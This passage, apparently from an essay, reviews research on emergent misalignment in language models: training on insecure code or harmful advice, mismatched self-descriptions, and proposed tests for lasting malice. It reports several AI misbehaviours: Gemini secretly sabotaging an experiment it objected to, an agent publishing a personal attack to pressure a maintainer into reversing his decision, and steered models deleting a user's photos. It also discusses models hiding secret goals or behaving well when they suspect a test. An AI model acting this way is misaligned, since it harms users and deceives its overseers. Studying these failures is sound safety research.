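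The models trained on evil answers became hostile on other subjects too, and did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge. The models trained on wrong answers did worse on the test and showed almost no hostility. So the hostility can't have come from a general loss of ability.

This supports the character explanation less than it seems to. The evil answers were already hostile, so it isn't very surprising that models learned hostility from them. The near-zero result for wrong answers also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that wrong advice produced substantial misalignment in GPT-4o in every subject they tried. Model size might explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Wang and colleagues cite other researchers who got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a 14-billion-parameter model, about the size of the larger one here. The details of the training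 data and scoring may matter more than either team's explanation accounts for.

Developers can quickly remove most of whatever the model learns. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become hostile after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. So the hostility was shallow, at least in this case. But we can't tell from this experiment whether a malicious agent would protect its goal, because the researchers changed the network directly and gave it no opportunity to resist.

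### What harmful models say about themselves

If training gave these models a single malicious character, their descriptions of themselves should match their behavior. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, on six kinds of bad material: insecure code and harmful advice about money, medicine, extreme sports, law and security. They then gave each copy five kinds of test.

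In the first, the model answered 350 questions on subjects like dangerous activities and social stereotypes, and another model judged how harmful the answers were. In the others, the model had to

- rate how aligned or misaligned it was;
- read descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a harmful one, and choose the one it resembled;
- pick out its own earlier answer when shown it beside an opposite one;
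- predict how harmful the judge would find its answers.

The models trained on financial, medical and sports advice behaved like open villains. They chose the description of the harmful AI in 96–100% of trials. When the researchers took the worst of ten attempts at each question, 87–93% of these models' answers were harmful. The models claimed their harmful answers as their own but often failed to claim their harmless ones.

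The models trained on code, law and security did similar harm but never chose the harmful AI's description. The security model gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 97% of questions, yet it chose the well-behaved AI's description every time. The model trained on insecure code recognised 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its seriously harmful ones. Weckauff and colleagues call these personas "inverted", and use "coherent" for personas whose self-descriptions match their conduct.

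They found much the same split in a model from a different company, Llama 3.1 70B.

| Llama's training data | Chose the harmful AI as more like itself | Claimed its own seriously harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 76% | 67% |
| Legal advice | 14% | 41% |
| Security advice | 10% | 30% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% |

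The models with inverted personas don't look much like clever liars, even though a clever malicious agent would also call itself well behaved. They rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 is fully misaligned, while the original Qwen model rated itself 0.04. A careful liar would have stayed close to 0.04. In a preliminary study of the models' activations, Weckauff and colleagues also found that the patterns for doing harm were almost unrelated to those for describing oneself as harmful. Training seems able to change a model's conduct much more than its description of itself.

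The coherent models, which openly call themselves malicious, don't necessarily have more self-knowledge than the inverted ones. A model playing a malicious character will call itself malicious because that character would, just as an actor playing Macbeth can confess to murder. When researchers asked the models to predict how harmful their answers would be, the coherent models did no better than the inverted ones.

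Different models can also describe themselves differently after the same training. In Betley and colleagues' study, GPT-4o rated its own alignment 40 out of 100 after training on insecure code, while Qwen chose the well-behaved AI every time. So asking a model whether it is malicious is a poor test, and we may learn more from the answer about its training data than about what it will do.

### Hostility that depends on the question

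A consistently malicious model should be hostile on all kinds of subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the hostility of emergently misaligned models depends heavily on how closely a question resembles the training data.

To measure the resemblance, they ran the model on the training prompts *before* the harmful training and averaged its activations. They then ran it on a new question and calculated

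distance = 1 − cos(*q*, *c*)

Here *q* is the list of activations for the new question and *c* is the average for the training prompts. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so a small distance means the original model processes the question much like the training prompts.

After the harmful training, another model scored the trained models' answers to 822 questions for "evilness", from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of models and training data, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the nearest questions always got the most evil answers. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07. The relationship across individual questions is probably weaker than −0.73 suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer of each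 network where the correlation was strongest.

They then compared four models trained on insecure code with the original versions of those models playing a villain. In one setup, they told the original model to be evil. In the other, they showed it eight examples of evil answers before each question. The table gives the correlation between distance and evilness for each model.

| Source of the hostility | Qwen3.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Olmo-3.1 | Gemma-3 | Average correlation | Average evil score |
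|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful training | −0.856 | −0.644 | −0.645 | −0.836 | −0.745 | 27.7 |
| Instructions to be evil | −0.079 | −0.280 | −0.663 | +0.693 | −0.082 | 49.9 |
| Eight evil examples | +0.228 | −0.005 | +0.773 | +0.720 | +0.429 | 17.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that harmful training doesn't switch a model to a general evil persona. If it did, the trained models should have behaved like models instructed to be evil. The instructed models were nastier on average, and their nastiness usually had little to do with insecure code. Their average of −0.082 is misleading, though, because it comes largely from Olmo and Gemma cancelling each other out. Olmo behaved almost identically whether it was trained on insecure code or only instructed to be evil. Training and instruction produced clearly different behavior in three of the four models, which isn't enough to support a general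 law.

The idea of a persona could also hold in a weaker form, in which a model learns a character that appears only in certain settings. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered ordinary questions harmlessly, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues also returned to the classroom version of the insecure code, which had seemed safe. When the questions resembled the classroom requests, a newer model, GPT-4.1, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time.

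These results don't rule out malice altogether, because malice can be selective, as Bob's is. But his cruelty is directed at particular victims, as in a family feud, so it persists across settings, while the fish model's hostility depends on the topic of conversation.

Small changes to a question can greatly change how malicious a model's answers are. Li and colleagues added random scraps of text to the ends of eight questions, which left their meaning largely unchanged. The average evil score for the same question then varied by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. A settled wish to hurt people probably wouldn't depend so much on irrelevant text.

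*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) suggests that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep any character steady. Costa and Vicente had models play 100 different people and answer a questionnaire about moral values, repeating each question ten times. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme answers 19% of the time before training on insecure code and 73% afterwards. Its answers also became less stable. In 109 of 3,000 cases, the same character gave answers to the same question that were at least four points apart on a five-point range, which never happened before the training. Training on secure code also made the characters less stable, but to a smaller degree, so the harmful material explains only part of the effect.

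### Newer models acting on their own

Most of these experiments used models that researchers had deliberately trained on harmful material, and most tested short answers to questions. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) instead looked for harmful behaviour by leading companies' models acting as agents in simulated jobs. The failures they describe mostly involved a model helping a user do something wrong or acting on its own objections to a task. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 11 of 20 runs after objecting that the experiment would remove another model's ability to report on itself or withdraw consent. This was deceptive, but Gemini was apparently trying to protect the other model and had no evident wish to hurt the researchers.

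Lynch and colleagues also mention a real incident that looks more like revenge. A volunteer who helps maintain a popular piece of software rejected a contribution from an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him. They say the purpose was to make him reverse the decision. If so, the attack was extortion, like the blackmail in Anthropic's earlier experiments.

Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, so their rates don't measure how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. Their main cases showed no obvious malice, but that isn't very reassuring, because they didn't design a test that could separate malice from other motives.

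### What a borrowed villain implies about a superintelligence

The experiments give some support to the view that evil needs human motives. The toxic persona comes from human writing, and the most hostile models seem to imitate familiar kinds of villain. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI assistants to come from recognisable traits like ambition, paranoia and resentment, not from alien drives. They suggest that an assistant, conscious or not, could sabotage its developer out of revenge if its training led it to play a character who felt mistreated.

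But the models acquired these characters without human bodies, hormones or ancestors. If malice requires human motives, a machine may be able to learn working versions of them from human writing. It may also learn motives from stories about machines. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about hiding a secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", a goal it had almost certainly got from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which adding more descriptions of bad AI to a model's pre-training made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding more descriptions of good AI made it behave better. So human writing is also one of the best tools for preventing the malice that models might learn from it.

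Whether a superintelligence would still have a character copied from people depends on how developers build it. Programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any human through reinforcement learning alone, without imitating people. Marks and colleagues think much more reinforcement learning could make the characters learned in pre-training less important, though they didn't notice this happening in 2025, when companies greatly increased such training. If the characters fade, hatred copied from people should fade with them, and Byrnes's worry about ruthless indifference becomes more relevant. A superintelligence that kept such a character might be much better than GPT-4o at staying in it.

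The present results give little evidence of how much better a more capable model would be at staying hostile. GPT-4o became hostile more often than the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini showed no hostility unless the researchers asked for code, which led Evans to suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable. Three models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and a model that is easier to turn hostile won't necessarily stay hostile for longer.

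### How to test for lasting malice

A convincing test would have to let an agent give something up to hurt someone, and gain nothing in return. Economists already use a game like this with people. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants received 40 pence, which they could spend on reducing other people's bonuses, with no gain to anyone.

Such a game could measure *w*, the weight an agent gives to Beth's welfare. If the agent gives up *c* to reduce her welfare by *h*, the result is worth

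−*c* − *w* × *h*

to it. An indifferent agent will pay nothing to hurt her. If an agent will pay up to 2 points to take 10 from Beth, its *w* is −0.2. Repeating the offer with different victims would show whether its malice is general or selective.

The choice of victim affects what the game measures. In the 2026 experiment, the participants who lost money had earned it by looking up answers from a language model, and the researchers were testing whether others would punish them for that. *Outraged AI* (2025) gives language models a similar choice. A model watches one player divide 30 points with another, and can spend up to 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The study concludes that models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness. A model that punishes a selfish divider may only be enforcing fairness, so spending points to ruin a generous one would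 be much better evidence of malice.

The agent also has to care about what it gives up. A language model may give up points because they mean nothing to it, and Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. A better test would let the model hurt someone only by doing tedious work or failing at its assigned task. Buckels and colleagues used tedious work this way when they made students count letters before each blast of noise.

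*The Pain Axis* (2026) comes close to testing for pointless harm, though the models had nothing obvious to lose by choosing it. In one test, a model could delete a user's photos or do nothing. It never deleted them under normal conditions. When researchers steered it with a vector for pain, it deleted them 75% of the time, compared with 13% when they steered it in a random direction and 3% with a vector for fear.

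The model's other choices make malice an unlikely explanation. Under pain steering, it also chose to delete its own weights 75% of the time and another model's weights 58% of the time. But it never chose to send the user a false answer instead of an accurate one, which would have been an easy way to do harm. It seems to have become generally destructive. A test of malice therefore needs to include a chance to destroy something nobody cares about, so that researchers can distinguish a wish to hurt people from a tendency to destroy things.

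Other changes to the situation would help distinguish malice from behavior that resembles it. The table shows what to expect from each kind of agent.

| Change to the situation | Malicious agent | Indifferent agent with another goal | Model playing a villain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm no longer helps with the task | Continues | Stops | Continues if the story calls for it |
| The agent learns that the victim isn't real | Loses interest | Continues if the task still requires it | Continues |
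| Nothing in the prompt suggests a villain any more | Continues | Continues if harm is useful | Stops |
| Hurting the victim now helps the task less than leaving them alone | May continue | Stops | Depends on the story |

Researchers would have to repeat these tests over long tasks. Suppose a plot against someone takes 50 steps and fails if the model behaves well at any of them. A model that was hostile 90% of the time, independently at each step, would complete the plot only about once in 200 attempts. At the 20% rate found in the original GPT-4o experiment, it would complete even ten steps only about once in ten million attempts.

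Steps in a real task aren't independent, though. Marks and colleagues point out that once a model starts complying with a harmful request, it will probably continue, because text that starts that way usually continues that way. A hostile character might therefore last much longer within one task than these figures suggest, then disappear when the next task begins. Researchers could test this by interrupting the agent, giving it unrelated work, compressing its records and checking whether it returns to the same victim.

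A capable malicious agent might also behave well whenever it suspected a test. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of the severe misbehaviour behind the 2026 break-ins, and those models weren't even trying to hide it afterwards. Looking inside a model may help, because Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model's answers still showed no misalignment.
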